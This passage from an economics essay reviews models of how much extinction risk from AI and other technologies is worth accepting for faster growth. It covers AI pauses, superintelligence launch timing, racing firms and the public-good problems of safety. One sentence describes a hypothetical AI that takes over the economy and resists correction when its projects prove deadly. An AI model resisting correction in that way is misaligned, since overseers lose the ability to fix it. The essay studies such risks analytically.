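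These results depend on the benefits arriving in a world much like today's. Clancy assumes a 2% chance each year that something changes the world so much that past trends no longer apply. Most of this is the chance of transformative AI, which he put at 1.6% a year in 2024. If the annual chance is 2%, the world has a 22% chance of staying on its present course for the 74 years the benefits take to arrive. If the annual chance is 5%, that falls to 2%, but the world still has a 46% chance of staying on course for the 15 years until the danger begins. A higher annual chance would therefore remove most of the benefits Clancy counts but much less of the danger.

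### If an engineered virus could end civilisation

The figures above leave out extinction. Clancy uses the tournament's forecasts to estimate a yearly extinction risk from engineered pathogens of about 0.0002% for the superforecasters and 0.023% for the experts. He then calculates how valuable the future after the next great change would have to be for the extra risk to outweigh the benefits of science. In the realistic model, it would have to be worth about 19,000 years of today's global welfare with the superforecasters' figure and only 95 years with the experts'. The expected future in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example exceeds 500,000 years, so someone who counted all those years equally would stop science for a year on either forecast.

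This result arises because faster science brings forward the start of the dangerous period but not its end, which depends on the world changing for some other reason. With a 2% chance of such a change each year, the danger lasts 50 years on average, so starting it a year early adds about 2% to the total risk. To make up for this, a programme that sped up science by a year would also have to make each later year about 2% less dangerous. By comparison, Clancy estimates that a year of science reduces deaths from ordinary causes by 0.26%.

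If science also ended the danger sooner, the world would spend less time in it. The tournament gives this possibility some support. The experts' forecasts imply that the yearly chance of a major engineered pandemic falls from 0.41% to 0.13% after 2050, although the superforecasters' forecasts imply a fall only from 0.06% to 0.05%. Scientists may also have already published the dangerous discoveries, in which case stopping science would sacrifice its benefits without delaying the danger.

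Clancy thinks there is a 75% chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth, partly because participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to expect less danger. He gives even odds that the danger still depends on new discoveries, and even odds that faster science cannot shorten the dangerous period. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance that the experts are right and faster science makes extinction more likely. He concludes that funders should usually pursue faster science and lower risk as separate goals. But he acknowledges that the losses in that 6% of cases could outweigh the gains in the rest, and he declines to calculate whether they do. His odds imply an equal 6% chance that the danger is high and faster science reduces it, so the answer would depend on which effect was larger.

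### Waiting to learn

Society can also develop a technology quickly but adopt it slowly. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy that can switch sector by sector to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some sectors that have already adopted it will be unable to switch back.

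Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming, but every quiet year makes it less likely. In their example, the initial probability is 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without one, the probability has fallen to 8%, and after 40 years to 3%. A sector should switch when

extra output now > yearly chance of disaster × chance of being stuck × value of what would be lost.

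Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology would be unable to switch back after a disaster, and the damage would be one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. If the new one improves by 2.6% a year, then under the rule the safest sectors switch after about 18 years and the most dangerous after a little over 40.

If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, the safest sectors should switch sooner, after about 9 years, but the most dangerous should wait almost 60 years. The damage grows with the power of the technology, so being stuck with a faster-improving one is worse. Waiting also forgoes relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. Faster improvement is a reason to wait longer only if the damage exceeds the benefits. If the damage is smaller, it is a reason to adopt sooner.

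In this model, knowledge about the danger improves as time passes, like the safety factor in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's counterexample. The resulting policy is also a form of differential development, applied to the uses of a single technology. Sectors where misuse would do the least harm adopt the technology first. Private firms may choose a different order because they consider only the damage they would bear themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman show that temporarily barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology can be better than leaving firms to decide.

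They assume that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people discover harms mainly through use, trying the technology in a few sectors could teach them more than waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning, and for a firm that knows more than its regulator and cares less about the harm. The regulator's safest policy is then a speed limit, which caps how far the firm may expand the technology in each period and changes as evidence comes in. They reach the same conclusion when time also allows people to develop protections. But people can learn about an existential danger from use only through near misses and smaller disasters, so more of the learning has to come from research and waiting.

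## How much risk is worth taking for faster growth

A society that cared only about survival would choose the speed of progress with the least cumulative risk. But people also want to be richer and live longer, so some progress may be worth having even if it makes a catastrophe more likely. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how much extinction risk from AI people should accept in return for much faster growth.

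### A rule for when to stop

Suppose people can switch on an advanced AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g. Each year it runs, it has a probability δ of killing everyone. If people run it for T years, they survive with probability e^(−δT), and survivors consume

c = c₀e^(gT)

in every year afterwards. Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and by assuming that consumption stops growing when people switch the AI off.

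Running the AI for one more year adds g × u′(c)c to the welfare of every future year and brings a probability δ of losing u(c) in each of them. As in Jones's roulette model of research, people should stop when the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when

v(c) = g/δ,

where v(c) is again the relative value of a life-year.

With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, people should stop taking the risk once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. Today a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. The table gives Jones's results, plus a row for γ = 1.25 calculated with the same rule.

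| Curvature, γ | Years of running AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 1.25 | 13 | 3.8 | 13% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When γ is 1, people in the model accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. When γ is 2, people stop taking the risk once consumption has risen 57%, because by then a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

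With 10% growth and a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is only 5. That is below today's value of 6, so people should not switch the AI on at all, whatever the curvature γ is. Curvature affects only how long to run the AI once it is on. The highest yearly risk worth taking today for 10% growth is 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

Jones made up the 1% and 2% figures for illustration, and nobody can measure the danger of AI precisely enough to tell them apart. Yet when γ is 1, the 1% figure leads to forty years of explosive growth and the 2% figure leads to none.

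### Why rich and poor should disagree

The highest yearly risk worth taking is g/v(c), which falls as people grow richer. For 10% growth it is:

| Consumption (US average today = 1) | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 1.4% | 0.4% |

Getting richer makes people more willing to pay for safety and less willing to gamble for more wealth. If γ is 2, a country that would accept a 1% yearly risk from AI today should refuse it once its income has doubled. Jones expects poor people to be more willing than rich people to take such gambles, because extra consumption is worth a lot to the poor.

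This prediction assumes that AI raises everyone's consumption by the same percentage. If most of the gains went to the owners of AI companies, poor people would run the same risk for a smaller reward. The people who decide may also be unrepresentative. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to make the choice, and think their public conduct suggests unusually little aversion to existential risk. Some of them are extremely rich, so wealth evidently does not make everyone cautious. Competition may also push these leaders to go ahead.

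### Unlimited consumption and longer lives

In Jones's second model, AI carries a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite immediately. AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting, using figures from the 2023 version of the paper.

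| Curvature, γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones finds unappealing. If γ is 2, even infinite consumption adds little because utility has a ceiling. On a scale where a year at today's average American consumption is worth 6, the ceiling is 7, and ordinary growth would gradually supply much of the difference.

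Longer lives avoid this ceiling because they add whole years instead of making each year slightly better. In the model, future welfare loses 1% of its weight each year to impatience (after allowing for births) and another 1% to mortality, so an endless stream of equally good years is worth 50 times as much as one year (1/0.02). Halving mortality raises this to about 67 times (1/0.015). People would accept up to a 25% chance of losing everything for that improvement, even if their consumption did not rise.

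Houlden's (2024) forum post, also called *The AI Dilemma*, summarises a later version of the model. This version separates people's impatience about their own lives from the weight the planner gives to later generations. The post includes the same 25% figure.

Jones's calculation treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same chance of dying either way. He acknowledges that many people feel the risk of extinction is worse. Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary reason for this, which is that births can make up for individual deaths but not for the death of everyone.

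Putting more weight on the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. When Jones lowers the discount rate by about one and a half percentage points, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, because extinction would destroy more. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Jones holds the birth rate fixed in this calculation, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In another case, with a fixed number of births each year, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population and justifies a risk of up to 50%.

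These high figures hold only if the gamble is the only way people can ever get the longer lives. If ordinary medicine would provide them a century later anyway, the gamble would gain just one century of longer lives while still risking the whole future.

### Why another model allows far less risk

*The Economics of p(doom)* reaches much stricter conclusions. Growiec and Prettner compare ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with 30% growth after AI has taken over the economy and its important decisions. With γ at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, their planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%, but with γ at 1, the limit is 45%. (One passage of the April 2026 version misprints the 0.28% as 0.0028%.)

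The limit is strict mainly because they place such a high value on life. Their figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as the level at which life is just worth living. With γ at 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for the average American, which is more than Jones's $10 million for all of a person's remaining years. If a year of life is instead worth 6 years of consumption, with everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

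Growiec and Prettner also consider extinction that comes long after the takeover. An AI might begin with good goals but resist correction when circumstances change, for example when its projects turn out to have deadly side effects. With γ at 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it were at least 196 years away. This is equivalent to the earlier trade-off, because at a 3% discount rate everything after year 196 carries 0.28% of the weight of the whole future. With v at 6, the planner would accept extinction as early as about year 63.

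A planner who discounts the future at 3% accepts the end of humanity in exchange for six good decades because later generations count for very little. In Growiec and Prettner's model with γ = 1.5, lowering the rate to 0.2% reduces the acceptable immediate risk from 0.28% to 0.08%.

### Growth that would happen anyway

Jones's stopping rule assumes that consumption never grows without AI. Houlden instead lets it grow by 2% a year whenever the AI is off. In the example with 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, this change reduces the optimal length of time to run the AI from 37 years to 15 when γ is close to 1. When γ is 2, people should never switch it on.

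Ordinary growth weakens the case for AI in two ways. AI now adds only 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10, and extinction destroys a future that would have become richer anyway. If g₀ is growth without AI and γ is 1, the rule becomes

v(c) + g₀/ρ = (g − g₀)/δ.

The right-hand side is 8. At a discount rate of 4%, g₀/ρ is 0.5, so people stop when v reaches 7.5, after 15 years. At 2% they stop after 10 years. At 1% they never start, even though γ is 1, the value in Jones's table most favourable to the gamble. A lower discount rate gives more weight to later generations, who would be rich even without AI and so gain little from faster growth but could lose everything.

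A forum post, *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, gives a reason why Jones's assumption may become more realistic. If AI comes to drive nearly all innovation, stopping it would halt most technological progress. Growth without AI would then be close to zero, and the original rule would apply again. But that describes a world that already depends on advanced AI, and people deciding whether to build it can still expect ordinary growth if they refuse.

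### Waiting for safer AI

Jones also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer before using it. Houlden studies this with an AI that brings 30% growth at a yearly risk of 1%. A six-month pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9% a year. In most of the cases, the pause does slightly more harm than good because it delays the benefits. In the best case, with low curvature, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%.

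When people can choose the length of the pause, Houlden's corrected code finds worthwhile pauses in cases where the original post's table had none. The post had wrongly concluded that pausing was worthwhile only if utility had low curvature. In a correction added in August 2025, Houlden explained that the original code had found local optima, meaning choices that were better than similar ones but not the best overall.

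The best length of pause can depend heavily on the discount rate. If γ is 2 and each year of pausing lowers the yearly risk by 10%, the best pause in Houlden's model is about five years at a discount rate of 4% and about fifteen at 2%. The longer pause cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.22%, and people then run the AI for about six years, instead of the two and a half they would have chosen without pausing. In this case, pausing leads to both more safety and more growth.

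Houlden warns that a pause alone would not make AI safer. The model assumes that useful safety research is done during the pause, and it leaves out the cost of that research.

### When to launch superintelligence

The value of longer lives is central to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die within decades unless medicine improves dramatically.

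Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. If a successful launch kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. A launch that kills everyone with probability x therefore lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%.

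Most of this tolerance comes from the later centuries of those long lives. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If it added all those centuries but people discounted future years at 3%, the limit would be 44%.

Waiting may also make the launch safer, so Bostrom next asks how long to wait. A year's delay costs the average person a 1-in-40 chance of dying first, and in return the danger of the launch falls. If that danger shrinks continuously at a rate r, the best time to launch is when it has fallen to

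(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The table applies this formula without discounting.

| Fall in launch risk per year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk is 20% today | Wait if 50% | Wait if 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
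| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. If safety hardly improves, waiting gains little, and if it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. Discounting at 3% lengthens the 8-month wait to 2.6 years, but the wait falls to zero if life after the launch is also twice as good as today's.

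Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, when they can study the system itself and use it to help with the research. In a model with this burst of progress, the best plan is often what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers build the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before fully deploying it.

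He then adds safety tests. The planner knows only that the system's initial risk is one of seven values from 1% to 99%, and runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth. A system's chance of failing a test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe if launched. The planner does best by launching early after repeated passes and waiting longer after failures. The tests are good at exposing very dangerous systems but can rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

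People of different ages should want different launch dates. If the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the same formula implies that someone with five years left to live should want an immediate launch, while someone with sixty should prefer to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or ill have less to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best launch date earlier.

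If medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, the case for hurrying would be weaker. Bostrom imagines that age-related decline is about to slow by 90%. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then lead to no more deaths than waiting less than ten years does now.

Bostrom does not recommend a particular policy, because nobody controls the timing and a badly run pause could make things worse. For example, development might move to less careful countries or to the military, or a temporary ban might become permanent. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

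### Counting people who do not exist yet

The most consequential choice in Bostrom's paper is to leave out future generations. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* worried that people would quote its calculations as general support for acceleration. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's viewpoint all things considered, but that it could be one part of a more complex moval view. He had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but left it for future work that he says may never get done.

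The answer could be quite different under the earlier model in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), which weighs the one-off danger of launching superintelligence against the state risk that builds up while humanity waits. If superintelligence would end the state risk, the best time to launch for lasting survival is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch by the same percentage as another year of state risk would lower the chance of surviving until the launch.

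Suppose the launch risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, and the state risk is 0.1% a year. Someone who wanted to maximise humanity's chance of lasting survival would wait 29 years, until the launch risk was below 1%. Bostrom's formula for existing people gives a wait of 8 months. This wait is shorter because 2.5% of existing people die in an average year of waiting, while humanity's risk of extinction is only 0.1% a year.

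Even for humanity as a whole, the best launch risk is above zero. In the example, it would be about 3% if safety improved by only 3% a year. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to take a risk of a few percent.

Binder also warns that selfish developers, who value their own survival but not the distant future, would accept more danger, so sharing safety techniques with them may not make the world safer. Suppose a developer follows the rule for existing people and launches once the risk falls to 19%. A discovery that cut today's risk from 80% to 50% would bring the launch forward by about four and a half years, but the risk at launch would still be 19%.

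## Whether richer societies do buy more safety

In most of the models, one planner decides for everyone, so rising willingness to pay leads directly to more safety. In reality, nearly 200 governments and many more firms make the decisions. Researchers can't test whether richer civilisations avoid extinction more often, because they have only one civilisation to observe, but they can check which other dangers countries have reduced as they grew richer.

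### Air pollution

The shape of the existential risk Kuznets curve comes from research on pollution. In 1991 the economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger studied whether a free-trade agreement would damage Mexico's environment by making the country richer. They compared air quality in cities around the world and found that sulphur dioxide and fine smoke were worst at incomes of about $4,000 to $5,000 per person, roughly Mexico's level at the time. They argued that further growth would make Mexico cleaner.

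Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson (2002), in *Reexamining the Empirical Evidence for an Environmental Kuznets Curve*, repeated a later version of this analysis with corrected readings and ten more years of data. The corrections were large. For sulphur dioxide, old and new readings that seemed to come from the same place and year had a correlation of only 0.75. The table shows the income, in 1985 dollars, at which each pollutant peaks.

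| Pollutant in city air | Data | Income per person at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur dioxide | Original readings, 77 cities, 1977–1988 | $4,000 |
| Sulphur dioxide | Corrected readings, same cities and years | $13,700 |
| Sulphur dioxide | All readings, 102 cities, 1971–1992 | $20,100 |
| Smoke | Original or new readings | About $6,000 |
| Suspended particles | Original or new readings | None (pollution falls throughout) |

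The last peak for sulphur dioxide is at an income above $18,100, the highest in the data. In the new data, sulphur dioxide falls as poor countries grow, then starts to rise at an income of $7,000 to $9,000. The shape of the curve changes again with small changes to the statistical method, such as averaging income over a longer period. Harbaugh and colleagues conclude that the data offer little support for an inverted U, although the peak for smoke remained after their corrections.

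David Stern (2015), in *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years*, explains part of the disagreement by distinguishing the concentration of pollution in a city's air from a country's total emissions. His own estimates support the curve for concentrations of particles in the air. But once he allows for other influences, sulphur and carbon emissions rise with income at every income level. A city can clean its air without reducing total emissions, by moving factories away or building taller chimneys.

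Sulphur emissions fell in many rich countries. Stern attributes much of this to changes over time that were separate from income, which could include better technology. He also suggests that rich countries reduced pollution partly because their economies were growing slowly. In fast-growing middle-income countries, the extra production outweighed similar efforts. This weakens the argument that the environmental Kuznets curve is a reason to grow faster.

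### Carbon dioxide

Carbon dioxide is a closer parallel to existential risk, because each country's emissions affect the whole world. The research behind the World Bank's 1992 report, which made the environmental Kuznets curve famous, found that carbon emissions rose with income at every income level. Using long-run growth rates, Stern and colleagues later found a statistically significant curve for both carbon and sulphur emissions. In their full sample, however, emissions would start to fall only at incomes higher than any country had reached.

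Some rich countries have since kept growing while their emissions fell. *Estimation of Latent Group Structures in Time-Varying Panel Data Models* (2025) cites several studies of this decoupling in high-income countries. The studies use production-based emissions, which leave out carbon emitted abroad to make the goods a country imports, so a country can lower its measured emissions by importing steel instead of making it.

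Even a real fall in emissions may not mean that people are paying for a safer climate. France cut its emissions in the 1980s by building nuclear power stations, mainly to depend less on imported oil. *Properties of Test Statistics for Nonparametric Cointegrating Regression Functions Based on Subsamples* (2023) reports tests in which the usual inverted-U equation clearly fails to describe the relationship between French income and emissions.

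### Deaths at work

Private risks have fallen much more clearly. According to the National Safety Council, accidents at work killed 37 of every 100,000 American workers in 1933 and 4 of every 100,000 in 1997. Income per person grew about sixfold over the same period, which began at the bottom of the Depression.

Higher incomes do not explain all of this improvement. Many Americans left mines and farms for offices, which would have lowered the death rate even if no mine had become safer. But workers who want safety can get it for themselves by turning down a dangerous job or by demanding higher pay for it, which gives the employer a reason to remove the danger. Voters can press their own government for safety laws that would benefit them.

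In these records, richer societies seem to buy safety most reliably when the people who pay for it are the ones it protects. The evidence is only suggestive, because carbon emissions are also unusually expensive to eliminate. Most of the world economy ran on fossil fuels, whereas a factory can often filter its smoke and keep operating.

### Why countries pay too little for shared safety

Safety from extinction is a public good, which benefits everyone, including those who paid nothing towards it. Each country therefore has a reason to hope that others will pay. Andrew Leigh, in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026), published by the Australian Treasury, gives this as one of several reasons why governments spend too little on survival. Others are that future generations cannot vote and that politicians get little credit for preventing a disaster.

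Suppose there are two identical countries and a list of possible safety measures. Each measure lowers the risk of extinction by the same amount, which is worth $10 billion to each country. The cheapest costs $3 billion, the next $6 billion, the next $9 billion, and so on.

A country that considers only its own people will pay for a measure if it costs less than $10 billion, so the two countries will buy three measures between them, for $18 billion. But each measure is worth $20 billion to the two countries together, so both would be better off sharing the $63 billion cost of six. Acting separately, they buy half as much protection and spend less than a third as much as they would together.

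Now suppose the countries grow richer until each measure is worth $20 billion to each of them, while its cost stays the same. Acting separately, they will buy all six measures, so growth makes them safer even though they cooperate no better than before. Acting together, they would now want thirteen.

Some global protection is cheap enough for one country to pay for alone. Leigh notes that better detection has lowered the risk from asteroids, and a single country's telescopes can warn the whole world. Countries have also cooperated when the cost was low. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out nearly all ozone-depleting chemicals, for which manufacturers could develop substitutes.

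Governments prepared less well for pandemics. They had warning from SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika, yet Leigh points out that many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020. These precautions would mostly have protected the countries' own citizens, so free-riding between countries cannot fully explain the failure to buy them.

### The planner's problem with many countries

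When Aschenbrenner announced his first draft in 2019, Trammell suggested comparing faster growth with better international coordination. Aschenbrenner had modelled only a single decision for the whole world. The simpler 2024 model makes a rough comparison possible.

Suppose that the world consists of N equal countries, that each causes an equal share of the hazard rate, and that each chooses its own consumed share for the benefit of its own people. If one country gives up 1% of its consumption, the world's hazard rate falls by only β/N percent. That country bears the full cost of the sacrifice, so it gives up consumption only while the hazard rate is above

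N/(β × W),

where W is again the value of the future in years of current consumption. For a single planner, the limit was 1/(β × W). Two countries will therefore tolerate twice as much danger as one planner who values the future equally, and ten countries ten times as much.

The next table applies this rule to Trammell and Aschenbrenner's numerical example, keeping all their other values.

| Countries that decide separately | Hazard rate peaks after | Hazard rate at the peak, per year | Chance of never destroying itself |
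|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the planner) | 25 years | 0.18% | 65% |
| 2 | 48 years | 0.28% | 49% |
| 10 | 105 years | 0.88% | 10% |

In every row the hazard rate eventually falls by 0.4% a year, because people in each country still care more about survival as they grow richer. The public-good problem delays the fall and makes the peak much higher, but lasting survival remains possible. Faster growth still helps, because it shortens the time spent at each level of technology.

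But cooperation helps far more. A ten-year leap in technology would raise the two countries' chance of lasting survival by about half a percentage point, while agreeing to act as one would raise it by 16 points. Benjamin Todd, commenting on the 2019 draft, suspected that extra spending on safety might also do much more good than extra growth. Aschenbrenner replied that this could definitely be so, but that spending on safety might help only temporarily, whereas even one year of slightly faster growth would permanently leave people richer and willing to spend more on safety.

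### War and arms races

Countries that free-ride still want a safer world, and they lose nothing when others take precautions. Rivals are in a worse position, because a country that holds back a dangerous technology may lose its lead to a rival that does not.

Carl Shulman, later a co-author of the $400 billion safety programme, made this his main objection to the 2019 model. He wrote that treating policy as one collective choice "is assuming away approximately all of the problem," in a passage that a commenter quoted in the forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft. A single planner for the whole world would build no nuclear arsenals for war and would have prepared for Covid-19 after SARS. AI developers would feel no competitive pressure to impose risks on the rest of the world.

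Shulman thinks that a world without these conflicts could have both high consumption and very low existential risk. He argues that while the conflicts persist, the level of consumption is not the main factor, because a country that fears conquest will build dangerous weapons however rich it is.

A simple example shows when he is right. Suppose that abandoning a weapon would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point but raise the country's chance of being conquered by three. If its people think conquest is half as bad as extinction, they will keep the weapon, because the added risk of conquest is as bad as a 1.5-point risk of extinction. Growth doesn't change their choice if it makes both losses worse in the same proportion. It would change their choice if the country stood to lose only money, because richer people care less about money relative to survival. Growth may therefore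 ease competition over markets more than competition over independence.

Nuclear history fits this view better than it fits a simple link with income. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 today, but the countries that built them grew richer during both the build-up and the reduction. Most of the reduction came with the end of the Cold War.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that poor policy can overturn their result, but only if the failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the safety that wealth brings. They call for more research on what distorts the regulation of risky technologies.

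The example with many countries supports them up to a point, since even ten uncooperative countries do not reverse the result as long as their number stays at ten. But a failure that slowly gets worse can reverse it. With the same values, the hazard rate stops falling if the number of independent decision-makers grows by 0.5% a year, and rises if the number grows faster. If technology grows by 2% a year, the 0.5% threshold equals about 19% more decision-makers each time technology doubles. Advances that let ever smaller groups engineer a virus could easily increase the number that quickly. Catastrophe would then be certain eventually, and faster economic growth could bring it sooner.

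Aschenbrenner himself has been sceptical that governments will cooperate on AI. The post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes him as writing in 2024 that hopes for an international treaty on safety seemed "fanciful".

### A race between AI developers

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Investing more in safety makes a catastrophe less likely if the firm succeeds, but it slows the firm down and so reduces its chance of finishing first.

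If more firms share the same total resources, they devote a larger share to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, building AGI has negative expected value for the firm that builds it, yet the firms continue to race.

An invented example shows why. Suppose that AGI is worth 100 to the firm that builds it first, but that it has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, which would cost every firm 500. The expected value of building it is

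0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 500 = −20.

If a firm drops out and its rival builds AGI, the firm still faces the catastrophe, with an expected loss of 100. If it competes and has an even chance of winning, its expected loss is only 60. Both firms therefore compete, although both would be better off if neither did.

The expected loss from the catastrophe is 100 whether or not the firm competes, so it does not affect the firm's decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar cancellation in the timing of deployment, where a larger catastrophe does not deter the race. If this is right, the argument about growth fails where it matters most, because making people richer raises the value of what a catastrophe would destroy, but the racers ignore that value however high it is.

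The cancellation assumes that the rival will build AGI anyway, and just as dangerously. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits of winning. In the invented example, if the rival would stop when the firm stopped, the firm would be choosing between a loss of 60 and no loss.

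More competitors increase the danger in some models but not in others. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that two competitors are enough to create the danger and that additional ones make everyone less reckless. Only the most reckless player determines how far the others can go. Breaking up a duopoly would reduce the risk in that model but raise it in the 2026 model, so advice about how many AI companies there should be depends on which model is used.

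In the 2026 model, more resources also have a mixed effect on safety. If every firm has more to spend, AGI always arrives sooner, but whether it is also safer depends on the number of firms. According to an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, extra resources can let each firm spend more on both safety and new capabilities when there are few competitors. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources make a catastrophe more likely. Limiting access to computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few firms, but reduce it in one with many.

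These resources differ from the wealth in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, because a firm with more computing power does not value its employees' lives more highly. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft bachelor's thesis, combines the two ideas by adding competitors to Jones's problem of when to stop using a dangerous AI. The competitors stop once they are rich enough, but the outcome is often worse than they could have achieved by cooperating. Willingness to pay for safety can thus persist under competition in some models, though the result depends on what the competitors stand to lose.

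Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies help in some circumstances, including mergers, binding commitments and a cautious public project. A firm that can credibly commit to caution gives its rivals a reason to slow down too. According to UChicago Harris, this may explain why some AI leaders ask for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that binds every firm lets each one spend more on safety without falling behind.

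Leaders who ask for such rules are in effect saying that they would pay for safety if their rivals had to pay too. But a firm gives up little by endorsing a rule that has not yet taken effect, and a shared slowdown could also protect the companies already in front. A firm would give stronger evidence of its willingness to pay by accepting a limit that reduced its lead.
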